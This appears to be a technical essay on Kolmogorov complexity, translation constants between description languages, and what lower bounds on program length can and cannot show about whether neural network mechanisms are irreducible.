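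If B is universal too, the same argument with the languages swapped gives K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c′, where c′ is the length of an interpreter for A written in B. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the larger of c and c′, the translation constants. Solomonoff (1964), Kolmogorov (1965) and Chaitin (1966) found the theorem independently, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). Solomonoff called the interpreter the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other.

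The proof assumes that an A-program can carry a B-program inside it at no extra charge. Imagine a language that works like A except that the programmer must write every bit twice. It can still run any computation, but the B-program inside it doubles in length along with everything else, so no constant covers the difference. This is why the LessWrong post *turing complete vs turing universal* treats Turing-completeness, the ability to simulate every computation, as a weaker property than the universality that the theorem needs. Ordinary languages fall slightly short of the stronger property. Python source code has to carry a B-program as text, and the common base64 encoding makes it a third longer, unless the count allows a file of raw data beside the source. (A DSL too weak to express an interpreter falls outside the theorem altogether.)

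The theorem also holds for the looser targets. If a B-program matches a network within ε on a set of inputs D, the interpreter followed by that program does too, because it produces the same outputs.

### Carrying a lower bound from one language to another

Rearranging the inequality gives a rule for negative results:

```
if K_A(x) ≥ n, then K_B(x) ≥ n − c
```

Here c is the length of an interpreter for B written in A, the language with the lower bound. The rule does not use the interpreter for A written in B. When n is no larger than c, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the rule gives no information about B.

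If c is 200 bits and an exhaustive search of A up to 40 bits has found no program for the mechanism, then K_A is at least 41 and K_B is at least −159. The bound on K_B rules nothing out, because a program's length can't be negative. The mechanism may have a one-bit program in B. Translated into A, that program would follow a 200-bit interpreter, so a search that stops at 40 bits would not reach it. To rule out any program in B this way, the search would have to go past 200 bits and test about 3 × 10^60 programs, which would take about 10^47 years at a million programs per second.

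Now suppose that someone has proved a lower bound of 10,000 bits in A by some method other than exhaustive search, which could not establish a bound that large. With the same interpreter, the mechanism needs at least 9,800 bits in B, so the change of language lowers the bound by only 2%.

A time limit weakens the rule further. Interpreting a program takes more steps than running it directly. If each step of B takes ten steps of A to interpret, a search that stops A-programs after T steps can at best exclude B-programs that finish within T/10 steps.

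The rule is much stronger for a collection of mechanisms, because a program that describes all of them needs the interpreter only once. Suppose 100 mechanisms together need at least 100,000 bits in A, and an interpreter for B takes 2,000 bits. Then together they need at least 98,000 bits in B, an average saving of at most 20 bits each. A new language can give one mechanism a very short description, but it can't do so for many unrelated mechanisms unless its interpreter is long. The calculation has to use the joint figure, because 100 mechanisms that share a subroutine might need 1,000 bits each when counted separately but far fewer than 100,000 together.

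### How long real interpreters are

The shortest published interpreters are for languages designed to be tiny. Programs in binary lambda calculus, which John Tromp invented in 2004, are strings of bits built from only three constructions: defining a function, applying a function, and referring to a variable. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006) gave a 210-bit interpreter for the language, written in the language itself. A universal machine built from that interpreter took 236 bits, and Tromp's web page *Binary Lambda Calculus*, last edited in 2024, has a 232-bit one. By comparison, the universal Turing machine that Roger Penrose described in a popular book takes 5,495 bits.

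Those figures show how compactly a language can describe a computer, but a translation constant between two languages requires an interpreter for one written in the other. Tromp's two works contain interpreters for combinatory logic, which builds every program from two basic functions, and for Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions. Other programmers have written binary lambda calculus interpreters in machine code (Justine's web page, 2022) and in C (for the obfuscated-code contest IOCCC). code.golf's *Rankings* list the shortest Python solutions to a task on binary lambda calculus. In the opposite direction, from small languages to rich ones, *Making a Python interpreter in 1024 bytes* (Henley, 2026) fits a small part of Python into a C program. *LambdaLisp* is a Lisp interpreter with strings, objects and class inheritance, written as a single lambda term.

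| Interpreter for | Written in | Length in bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 124 | Tromp |
| Brainfuck | Binary lambda calculus (byte version) | 829 | Tromp |
| Binary lambda calculus | Python | 2,208 | code.golf |
| Binary lambda calculus | x86-64 machine code | 3,064 | Justine |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 | IOCCC |
| A small part of Python | C | 8,192 | Henley |
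| A feature-rich Lisp | Binary lambda calculus | 163,654 | *LambdaLisp* |

The Python figure depends on the winning solution being a full interpreter, but a contest entry only has to pass the tests. Henley's version of Python limits variable names to one lowercase letter and has no error handling, and he doubted that the whole language would fit.

All these lengths are upper bounds, because someone might write a shorter interpreter. Tromp's combinatory logic interpreter took 536 bits when he first translated it into combinatory logic. Better translation rules reduced it to 275 bits, and a different way of writing recursion reduced it to 263. Each bit removed from an interpreter strengthens by one bit every lower bound derived using it. In the code.golf ranking, the best entry is 276 bytes long and the next best is 359, a difference of 664 bits.

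How much a lower bound weakens also depends on the direction of translation. A lower bound in binary lambda calculus, minus 829 bits, is also a lower bound in Brainfuck. Converting a bound the other way requires a binary lambda calculus interpreter written in Brainfuck, which Tromp leaves as an exercise "for die-hard Brainfuck programmers".

The difference in program length for a particular object can be far smaller than the constant. Tromp compares a 167-bit program in binary lambda calculus that marks which numbers are prime with a Haskell program for the primes that takes 23 bytes, or 184 bits. An interpreter for all of Haskell in binary lambda calculus would surely take many thousands of bits, yet Tromp's program is 17 bits shorter than the Haskell one. A large constant allows for a much shorter program in the other language, but that program may not exist.

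Kolmogorov expected the constants to be fairly small. In the 1965 paper, which *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) quotes, he doubted that anyone could single out one language without being arbitrary. But he supposed that estimates from different "reasonable" languages would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be practically the same in any of them.

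The table supports Kolmogorov for pairs of minimal languages but contradicts him for the languages people use. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on 8-bit computers. From this they roughly estimate the constants between practical languages at 10,000 to 100,000 bits. Kolmogorov's example still holds. *War and Peace* has about three million characters, so at one bit per character, a low estimate for prose, its complexity is about three million bits, and a difference of 30,000 bits would be 1% of that.

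A few hundred bits can still be too many for some purposes. Leonid Levin pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, for instance when a theory gives each hypothesis a probability of about 2 to the power −K. A shift of 200 bits changes that probability by a factor of about 10^60. Levin wanted constants of a few tens of bits and proposed a construction he thought might achieve them, but as far as Bauwens and colleagues know, nobody has used it since.

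### Which claims about networks are large enough to carry over

A network's weights and the code that runs them are already a program for its mechanism, so no true lower bound can be much larger than the weight file. A small network may therefore have no bound that stays above zero after a change of language. At 32 bits per weight, the largest AlgoZoo network that ARC more or less fully understands takes up 1,024 bits. Subtracting a constant of 829 bits would remove most of the strongest possible bound, and subtracting 2,208 bits would probably remove all of it. The 432-weight network that ARC only partly explained takes up 13,824 bits. A bound near that size would stay above zero after a move between two minimal languages, but not after adding a Lisp as large as LambdaLisp.

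The constants soon stop mattering as networks grow. Lillicrap and Kording report that image classifiers did not readily shrink below 100,000 parameters, or 3.2 million bits at the same precision. Even LambdaLisp would lower a bound of that size by only 5%. For a language model with a terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, the size of every interpreter in the table is negligible.

But the n in the rule is the program length that the claim rules out, and this may be tiny compared with the model. The kilobyte explanation that Hendrycks and Hiscott think unlikely would be about 8,000 bits long. A proof that language A had no program that short would not rule out any program in a language whose interpreter takes 8,192 bits in A. A proof that A had no program below a gigabyte would still rule out programs of up to nearly a gigabyte in that language. The same problem arises for researchers who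 study one small circuit inside a large model, because their claims concern the length of a program for that circuit.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument about independent facts holds up much better under a change of language than a failed search does. Suppose a language model stores the megabyte or so of facts about language that they attribute to people, and these facts have no joint description in A shorter than 8 million bits. Then any description language with an interpreter of at most 100,000 bits in A still needs at least 7.9 million bits for them. One can doubt the premise, but changing the description language won't defeat the argument unless the new one contains most of the facts.

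### One fixed network and an unlimited choice of languages

Textbooks usually state the theorem as K_A(x) = K_B(x) + O(1), where O(1) is a bounded but unspecified amount. In this form, the theorem is about what happens as objects grow. If K_A(x) increases without limit while the bound stays fixed, the ratio of the two complexities approaches 1, so the choice of universal language matters proportionally less and less.

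A trained network is a single object, and the theorem is trivial for a single object if c is left unspecified, because the object's description lengths in any two languages differ by some constant. The theorem is also trivial for any finite collection of networks, since c can be the largest difference among them. It has content because the same c works for infinitely many objects. To learn anything from it about a particular network, somebody has to write the interpreter and measure its length.

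A change of language may also reverse which of two mechanisms has the shorter program. Suppose mechanism x has a shorter program than mechanism y in language A. The theorem guarantees the same order in language B only if the difference in length exceeds c + c′, the sum of the interpreter lengths in the two directions. If each interpreter is 1,000 bits long, a mechanism whose program is 1,500 bits shorter in A might have the longer program in B.

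There is also no largest constant. For any number m, we can define a language A_m that is the same as A except that every program must begin with m zeros. A_m is universal, because any A program runs in it once m zeros are added to the front. But every shortest program is exactly m bits longer than in A, so an interpreter for A written in A_m must be at least m bits long. If m is a million, no string has a program shorter than a million bits in A_m, so even the string "0" counts as irreducible relative to A_m at that length.

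The padded language lengthens every description by the same amount, but other languages also change how objects rank by complexity. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that a universal machine could be built on which a row of n zeros is more complex than any other string. A designer can also give any chosen mechanism a one-bit program, so no mechanism is irreducible in every universal language.

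The theorem suggests restricting the claim "no short program in any language" to languages that have an interpreter of at most C bits in A. If A has no program for the mechanism below n bits, none of these languages has one below n − C bits. With C = 100,000, a claim that none of them has a program below 8,000 bits requires a lower bound of 108,000 bits in A. The restriction makes the inference from A valid, but someone still has to choose A and C and defend the choice.

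### Network weights as a description language

A network can serve as a universal machine, with its weights as the program. Tiberiu Musat proved in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) how the size of such a program relates to Kolmogorov complexity. His networks are looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and gain one memory position at each pass. With unlimited passes, they can simulate any Turing machine.

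Each weight must be a whole multiple of a fixed step δ and stay within a fixed range. Musat measures a network by its weight norm, which for this purpose is

```
N = (sum of |weight|^p) / δ^p,      with p ≥ 1
```

For p = 2 this is the sum of the squared weights, in units of the smallest nonzero square. Common training methods push the same quantity down, a practice called weight decay. A zero weight costs nothing, and every nonzero weight adds at least 1. Let N(f) be the smallest norm of any such network, of whatever size, that computes the function f correctly on every input. Musat proved that

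```
N(f) / ( K(f) / log2 K(f) )  →  1      as K(f) → ∞
```

The proof translates in both directions, as the invariance theorem does. It turns a network into a program by listing the network's nonzero weights and adding a fixed piece of code that simulates the transformer. There are at most N nonzero weights, and recording the position of each takes about log2 N bits, so the program has at most N log2 N bits plus a remainder proportional to N. To turn a program into a network, the proof stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights in a large matrix. A small circuit reads the pattern back, and the rest of the network runs the program. Because a nonzero weight can be in any of a great many positions, its position alone carries about log2 K bits.

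The two measures differ by more than a translation constant. A norm of N corresponds to about N log2 N bits, and the gap grows with N, whereas an interpreter's length stays fixed. For a function with a complexity K of a million bits, K/log2 K is about 50,000, but the matrix in Musat's construction would need about 375,000 nonzero weights, 7.5 times as many. At 8 trillion bits it would still need twice the limiting value, and the formula for its size breaks down for programs below about 65,536 bits. A better construction might come closer, but the theorem gives no figure for a network of any particular size.

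The theorem's other assumptions also mean that it doesn't apply to most trained networks. It covers networks that loop without a fixed limit, while an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers for each output step. It requires the network to compute f exactly on all inputs. It also concerns the smallest possible norm, which training may not reach.

One half of the proof applies to any looped network of Musat's kind, not only one with the smallest norm. Such a network has a program of at most about N log2 N bits, plus the remainder, so a low norm is evidence that its function has a short program. A high norm is only weak evidence that no short program exists, because training searches through possible weights and can miss a network with a low norm, just as genetic programming can miss a short program.

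## Symbolic languages to which the theorem does not apply

The invariance theorem requires a language in which one can write an interpreter, and most symbolic languages used to describe networks are too weak for that. A decision tree performs a limited number of tests on its input and stops. An arithmetic expression performs each operation once. A finite automaton can read an input of any length, but it has only a fixed number of states in which to store information about it. RASP and related languages run each line of a program once unless someone adds a general loop.

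One direction of the theorem still holds for a DSL D of this kind, because a programmer can write an evaluator for D in a universal language U. The translation constant in this direction is usually small. For example, a Python function that evaluates decision trees takes a few lines, so a short decision tree guarantees a short Python program.

The other half of the theorem requires an interpreter for U written in D, and none exists. A mechanism whose shortest decision tree has a million leaves may have a one-line Python program.

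### Twenty-bit parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For three bits, an OR of ANDs can express it with four terms:

```
(a AND NOT b AND NOT c) OR (NOT a AND b AND NOT c)
  OR (NOT a AND NOT b AND c) OR (a AND b AND c)
```

Each term covers one of the four odd inputs. Most functions need far fewer terms than they have accepted inputs, because terms merge. For example, (a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b) simplifies to the single term a. In the majority function of seven variables, each of the 35 terms contains only four variables, so it covers eight of the 64 inputs that the function accepts.

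For parity, no terms can merge. If a term in a rule for 20-bit parity leaves out the seventh bit and is ever true, it is true for two inputs that differ only in that bit. One of them has an odd number of ones and the other an even number, so the rule gets one of them wrong. Every useful term must therefore mention all 20 bits, which makes it true for exactly one input. Half of the 2^20 possible inputs have an odd number of ones, so the rule needs 524,288 terms. A decision tree needs a leaf for each of the 1,048,576 inputs, because a path that skipped a bit would give the same answer to two inputs with different parity.

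The same function is short in many other languages:

| Language | Size of a program for 20-bit parity |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1,048,576 leaves |
| OR of ANDs | 524,288 terms |
| AND, OR and NOT, nested freely, no reuse of results | 448 mentions of an input bit |
| AND, OR and NOT, with reuse of results | 76 gates |
| Two-input XOR gates | 19 gates |
| Finite automaton | 2 states, for strings of any length |
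| Python | `sum(x)%2` |

The first two figures are exact minimums. The others are sizes that suffice.

The length of a program for parity depends as much on how a language lets primitives be combined as on which primitives it has. A two-input XOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, and a chain of 19 such gates computes the parity of 20 bits. The first gate combines bits one and two, the next combines the result with bit three, and so on. XOR can also be written as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which is four gates, so a language without XOR can compute parity in 19 × 4 = 76 gates if programs can reuse intermediate results. Adding XOR to that language saves 57 gates. If an OR of ANDs can use the XOR of two input bits wherever it could use a single bit, but deeper nesting is still forbidden, parity takes 512 terms, because the 20 bits form ten pairs and half of the 2^10 combinations of the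 pairs' XOR values have odd parity. The count falls to 19 gates only when XOR gates can also feed into one another.

Trained networks learn this function, as the recurrent networks in *Same behavior, different mechanism* did. Few network mechanisms are simpler than theirs, yet a researcher who tried to rewrite one of these networks as an OR of ANDs on 20-bit strings could correctly report that no program with fewer than 524,288 terms exists.

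### RASP and what transformers cannot express

Huang and colleagues extracted programs in a dialect of RASP. Boolean RASP, or B-RASP, is a stricter relative that suits proofs. Its programs work on rows of bits, with one bit for each position in the input string. At the start there is one row per symbol, which marks where that symbol occurs. Each line of the program then makes a new row from earlier ones. It can combine the bits at each position with AND, OR and NOT, or it can use an attention operation such as this:

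```
P(i) = V(i, j)   where j is the nearest position before i that satisfies S(i, j)
P(i) = D(i)      if there is no such position
```

S, V and D are Boolean formulas over the earlier rows. Variants of the operation use the farthest suitable position instead of the nearest, or search positions after i. The program accepts a string if the final row has a 1 at the last position. One line can mark every position right after an "a".

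Andy Yang, David Chiang and Dana Angluin proved in 2024 that B-RASP can express the same functions as a simplified transformer with "unique hard attention". In an ordinary transformer, each position takes a weighted average of information from many positions. With unique hard attention, it copies from only the highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule breaks ties by choosing the leftmost or rightmost.

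No B-RASP program computes parity for strings of every length. Lin and Barcelo (2025) explain in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates can imitate any hard-attention transformer, and that, by a classic theorem, such circuits cannot compute parity. The shortest-program length of parity in B-RASP is therefore infinite, although a two-state automaton can compute it.

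If the strings have exactly 20 bits, a short B-RASP program can compute parity. Nineteen attention lines bring the earlier bits to the last position, and 19 more lines combine them with XOR, expressed in AND, OR and NOT. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, point out that any fixed maximum length makes a program possible, because it leaves only finitely many strings to classify. So whether parity is impossible in B-RASP or takes 38 lines depends on which inputs the program must handle.

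Here the lower bound is informative about networks because the language resembles them. Strobl and colleagues report that transformers fail in practice to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. A bound in terms of decision trees would have given no reason to expect this failure. Transformers that may write out intermediate steps before answering are a different case, since with unlimited steps they can carry out any computation.

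### Transformers with no short formula or automaton

A network can also be much shorter than every equivalent program in an established symbolic language. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves this for hard-attention transformers. It compares them with three alternatives, including linear temporal logic (LTL), and measures the size of each description by the length of its binary encoding.

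LTL is a language for statements about the order of events, which engineers use to specify how hardware and software should behave. Besides AND, OR and NOT, it has operators that mean "since" and "until", which can be used to define "at the previous position" and "at some earlier position". For example, a formula can describe the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on by requiring that the last letter is b, every b comes right after an a, and every a except the first comes right after a b. Hard-attention transformers whose only information about the order of positions comes from masks, which hide either the earlier or the later positions, recognise exactly the sets of strings that LTL can describe. These transformers and LTL therefore differ only in how long their descriptions of those sets are.

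The proof builds a transformer that checks whether a string counts correctly. Consider strings made of blocks, each with a four-bit number, a letter and a separator:

```
0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a # ... # 1111 b #
```

At each separator, an attention operation finds the previous separator, and a Boolean formula checks that the number has gone up by one. Adding one in binary turns the trailing ones into zeros and the next zero into a one, and leaves the other bits unchanged, so the formula only has to consider four possible positions for that zero. The program also checks that the count starts at 0000 and ends at 1111, so it accepts only strings with all 16 blocks. With N bits instead of four, the formula grows roughly as N², but the shortest accepted string has 2^N blocks.

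The construction then extends the line to a grid. The counter restarts from zero after reaching its maximum, and each pass forms one row. At any cell, an attention operation can find the most recent cell with the same counter value, which is in the same column of the previous row. A small program can therefore compare symbols 2^N cells apart. This is enough to check the computation of a Turing machine with 2^N cells of tape, because each row can record the state of the tape and simple local rules connect one row to the next.

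Bergsträßer and colleagues chose a machine that also counts, treating its 2^n tape cells as the digits of a single binary number and going from all zeros to all ones. The size of the transformer that checks this run is polynomial in n (it grows no faster than some fixed power of n), but the shortest string it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 5, that is more than four billion, and for n = 10, the number has 309 digits.

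The lower bounds for the other languages follow from the length of that string. In a finite automaton, the shortest route from the start to an accepting state never visits a state twice. An automaton that accepts at least one string therefore accepts one shorter than its number of states, so an automaton equivalent to the transformer needs more than 2^(2^n) states. An LTL formula that accepts at least one string accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the formula's size, so an equivalent formula must be at least exponentially large in n. A recurrent network with D hidden numbers of k bits each is an automaton with at most 2^(kD) states, so kD must be at least about 2^n. The transformer can therefore be exponentially smaller than any equivalent formula or recurrent network, and doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent automaton.

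Bergsträßer and colleagues also proved that the gaps to formulas and automata get no bigger than this. Every hard-attention transformer has an equivalent LTL formula that is at most exponentially larger, which improves on an earlier doubly exponential translation. It therefore has an equivalent automaton that is at most doubly exponentially larger. Conversely, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger. A lower bound for automata therefore implies a lower bound for transformers, but a much weaker one. If the smallest automaton for a function has s states, the bound for transformers grows only as a power of log log s. When s is four billion, log₂ log₂ s is about 5.

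Compactness makes an extracted program harder to check. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a hard-attention transformer accepts any string, or whether two such transformers recognise the same strings. Both problems can be solved with memory exponential in the size of the input, and no algorithm can avoid exponential memory in the worst case. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption. For deterministic automata, both problems take only polynomial time. If an extraction tool returns the program "reject everything", confirming that it matches the transformer on strings of every length requires solving the first problem. Researchers can still test the program on a sample of strings.

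These lower bounds do not show that a typical trained transformer has no short formula. They require only that some family of functions shows the gap, and the proof uses a family built around enormous counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether training can find such compact transformers, and they leave the same question about size for ordinary softmax attention to future work.

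The doubly exponential lower bound in this example also depends on requiring the program to match the network on all strings, including those too long for anyone to supply. For n = 10, the shortest string the transformer accepts is too long to fit in any computer, so the transformer rejects every input it could actually be given. An automaton with a single state does the same, and it is one of the shortest programs possible.

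### Gaps that no computable function bounds

The gaps described so far all have a known upper limit, as do many others in automata theory. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves at once, and it accepts if any sequence of moves leads to acceptance. Gasarch's *On the Sizes of DFAs, NDFAs, CFGs, CSLs, and TMs* gives an example where this freedom helps, which is checking whether the letter with exactly n letters after it is an "a". A nondeterministic automaton does this with n + 2 states by guessing which letter this is and then counting to the end. A deterministic automaton needs at least 2^n states because it has to remember the last n letters, any of which might turn out to matter. For n = 20, that is 22 states against more than a million. But a nondeterministic automaton with k states always has a deterministic equivalent with at most 2^k states, so anyone who has the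 smaller automaton can calculate how large the other might be.

Between a DSL and a universal language there is often no such calculation. Let D be a DSL in which every program stops with the answer 0 or 1, and which can store any finite table. Finite automata and B-RASP both qualify. Pick any computable function f that never decreases, however fast it grows. For each number n, define a function h_n as follows:

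1. List all D-programs of at most f(n) bits.
2. On input i, run the ith program in the list on i and output the opposite of its answer.
3. If i is past the end of the list, output 0.

No program in the list computes h_n, because the ith one gives the wrong answer on input i. The shortest D-program for h_n is therefore longer than f(n) bits. D does have a program for h_n, because h_n is a finite table followed by zeros. A program for h_n in the universal language needs only an evaluator for D, some code for f, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits or a little more. For large enough n, this program is shorter than n bits, while every D-program for h_n is longer than f(n) bits. Since f can be any computable function, no computable function limits how much longer the D-programs can get. Computer scientists call this a non-recursive trade-off. Manuel Blum proved an early theorem of this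 kind in *On the Size of Machines* (1967). His theorem applies, for example, to languages that set a limit on each loop's repetitions before the loop starts.

We can therefore infer almost nothing about program length in U from a lower bound in D. A universal language has only finitely many programs below any given length, so if the shortest D-programs for a series of functions get longer without limit, the shortest U-programs must too. But their length may grow more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

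The same thing can happen between two languages that are both far from universal. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings, the kind linguists use to describe phrases inside phrases. It is as powerful as a nondeterministic automaton with a stack for memory. *On Measuring Non-Recursive Trade-Offs* (Gruber, Holzer and Kutrib, 2009) reports earlier work showing that if an ordinary finite automaton can do the same job as a deterministic automaton with a stack, then one of at most triply exponential size can do it. In 1971 Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer found that when the automaton with a stack is nondeterministic, there is no computable limit on the size of the finite automaton needed to replace it.

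*On the Sizes of DPDAs, PDAs, LBAs* (Beigel and Gasarch, 2015) shows where the limit is, with a proof that builds on an idea of Juris Hartmanis. A run of a Turing machine on a given input can be written as one long string of snapshots, with every second snapshot reversed. Given the machine and the input, a computer can easily construct a grammar that generates every string except a correct record of a run that halts. This is possible because a single mistake makes a record incorrect, and a machine with a stack can find the mistake by comparing two neighbouring snapshots.

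If the machine never halts, there is no correct record, so the grammar generates all strings and an automaton with one state can replace it. If the machine halts, the grammar generates every string except the correct record, and the automaton needs at least about as many states as that record has symbols. If a computable function limited the size of the automaton, somebody could calculate the limit, list every automaton up to that size, and check whether any of them leaves out a correct halting record. This would reveal whether the machine halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every machine.

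Gruber and colleagues note that a gap of this kind exceeds any difference between two reasonable ways of measuring size, so it doesn't matter whether one counts states, rules or bits. Hartmanis showed in 1980 that the gap between nondeterministic and deterministic automata with a stack has no computable limit, even if each nondeterministic automaton comes with a formal proof that an equivalent deterministic one exists (recounted in Salomaa, Salomaa and Smith, 2023, *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata*). We can therefore know that a DSL can express a mechanism without knowing how long the program might be.

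The proofs that such gaps exist don't establish how often they occur in practice. Beigel and Gasarch call a set of strings "unnatural" if it was constructed only to prove a theorem, and they count the records of Turing machines among these. For natural examples, they prove a doubly exponential gap between the two kinds of stack automaton. It would be surprising if an image classifier contained anything like h_n. Parity is a better warning for people who study networks, because it is an ordinary function that small networks learn.

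### What a lower bound in a DSL establishes

A lower bound proved in a DSL is a fact about a mechanism and a language together. It can be much more conclusive than a failed search. The proof for parity, for example, covers every possible OR of ANDs, including those no search would reach. With such a proof, a researcher can stop looking in that language and may also learn what to try next. The parity proof works because flipping any bit always changes the answer, which points towards an operation like XOR, whose output changes whenever a single input does.

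To check whether the bound applies to a small network with 20 input bits, a computer can run the network on all 1,048,576 inputs and test whether flipping any single bit always flips the answer. If it does, the network computes parity or its opposite, and both need 524,288 terms in the theorem's language. The check doesn't show how long a description of the network's mechanism would have to be in another language. Extending the bound to Python would require a separate proof, which is impossible for parity because `sum(x)%2` computes parity.

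Image classifiers usually lack even a bound in the DSL. A proof like the one for parity starts from an exact property of the function, and nobody knows a comparable property for "contains a pedestrian". When a researcher reports that no decision tree of reasonable size matches such a network, the evidence is normally a failed search, so its strength still depends on the detection rate.

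## When irreducibility can be proved

Anyone who claims that a network has a short program can settle the matter by producing one, which others can run beside the network to count the disagreements. The opposite claim covers every program below a stated length, including those nobody has written. In a weak language, a proof like the one for parity can exclude all of them at once. But people who call a network irreducible usually mean that it has no short program in a universal language either, and there a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's rules out nearly every such proof about a particular large network. For networks that have memorised random data, though, counting programs leads to almost the same conclusion as such a proof would, with overwhelming probability.

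### What a checked description looks like

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of networks into proofs about all possible inputs. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network uses a simple method. It gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies the number with the most weight.

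Each proof combines a calculation that turns the network's weights into a number with a mathematical argument that the accuracy can't be lower than that number. The most obvious calculation runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A second calculation uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If a network is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on the lists that mix them. This calculation takes about one four-millionth as many operations as the first and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. The calculations with the fewest operations rely on the whole explanation. They take about a sixteenth as many operations as the second and guarantee an accuracy of about 70% at best.

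The correct answer is always the largest number, so the guarantee also proves that a short program, the Python expression `max(x)`, gives the network's answer on at least 95.3% of inputs. The proof holds no matter how anyone found the program. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance.

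A weak guarantee is much less informative than a strong one, because the proof has to assume that any part of the network the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues replaced each of several matrices with its largest component, which left a small error in each. They then had to assume these errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

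They call errors of this kind "structureless", which here means only that they found no structure. Multiplying the matrices out shows that the errors stay small, but nobody knows a short reason why. The paper describes such components as ones that "appear to us as 'noise'" and suggests, explicitly as speculation, that often no short, human-readable reason exists.

### Why no proof can cover a large network

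No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of every string x. Suppose a 5,000-bit program could. A programmer could add a loop that goes through all strings, shortest first, until it finds one with a complexity above a million bits, and then prints it. The loop might take 500 bits, and the number one million takes 20. The result is a 5,520-bit program that prints a string no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist. The argument resembles the Berry paradox, in which the thirteen-word phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can name in fewer than fifteen words" names that number.

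Upper bounds on K(x) are still easy to find. A computer can run all short programs side by side, and whenever one prints x and stops, K(x) is at most the length of that program. The difficulty is that any program still running might print x later.

A mathematician might still hope to prove a lower bound for one particular network. Chaitin's theorem limits this hope. Take a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules so precise that a computer can check every proof. A program can then go through all possible proofs in order. Let it stop at the first proof of any statement of the form "K(x) > L", for some fixed number L, and print that x. If the search code and the axioms take s bits, the whole program takes about s + log₂ L bits, because it also has to contain L. Now choose L large enough that

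```
s + log2(L) < L
```

If the search stopped, a program shorter than L bits would print a string proved to need more than L bits. So a theory that proves only true statements cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any string x. When s is 20,000, L = 20,015 is large enough.

The limit depends on both the theory and the programming language. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin calculated it for four versions of LISP that he had designed for the purpose. If the theory takes N bits to write down, nobody can use it to prove that a specific object has a complexity above N + c, where c is 2,359, 1,127, 994 or 735 bits, depending on the version.

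In *Surprises in Logic*, Baez (2016) asked the programmer Bruce Smith to guess the limit using a more ordinary language, such as Python, and Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Smith thought the proof search would take a few hundred lines of code, or a few thousand bytes after simple compression.

If the limit is 3,000 bytes (24,000 bits), it is larger than the 432-weight network that ARC partly explained, so the theorem does not rule out a proof that this network has no program much shorter than its weights. But for an image classifier with 100,000 parameters, any provable lower bound on program length would be less than 1% of the size of the weights. For a language model with a terabyte of weights, it would be at most about three billionths.

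The kilobyte explanation, which Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt, is shorter than Smith's estimate, so Chaitin's theorem might not forbid a proof that no such program exists. But the proof would have to rule out roughly 2^8,000 programs, including many that never stop, and nobody knows how to do that for a real network.

Stronger axioms don't help much. Someone could add "K(x) > 1,000,000" as an axiom for some string x of which it is true, but the axiom has to spell out x. Writing down the theory then takes about a million bits or more, and the limit rises with the theory's length. Allowing approximate matches doesn't help either. Suppose a theory proved that no program below L bits matches a certain network within a stated error. A search program could find that proof, read the network's weights from it and run the network. The search program would then match the network itself, contradicting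 the proof if it is shorter than L bits.

A researcher who extracts a large program from a network can show that it works, but usually can't rule out a shorter one. Chaitin calls a LISP program elegant if no smaller one has the same output. He showed that no theory can prove a program elegant if it is more than 378 characters longer than the shortest program that lists everything the theory proves elegant.

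### Counting the short programs

Chaitin's theorem applies to particular objects. Baez notes that, for any bound, mathematicians can prove that infinitely many strings have a higher complexity, but above a certain point they can't prove this of any specific string. The proof that infinitely many such strings exist uses a counting argument, which also works for networks.

Suppose a researcher labels 10,000 images by tossing a fair coin for each. There are 2^10,000 possible lists of labels. A language has at most

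```
1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^9,899  =  2^9,900 − 1
```

programs shorter than 9,900 bits, and each of them prints at most one list. So fewer than one in 2^100 lists has a program that short. Since 2^100 is about 10^30, the researcher can safely assume that the coin didn't produce one of them.

This argument works for any language whose programs are strings of bits, universal or not, because the count is the same for all of them. It therefore needs no translation constant. The only condition is that someone fixes the language before tossing the coin, so that nobody can build the list into it.

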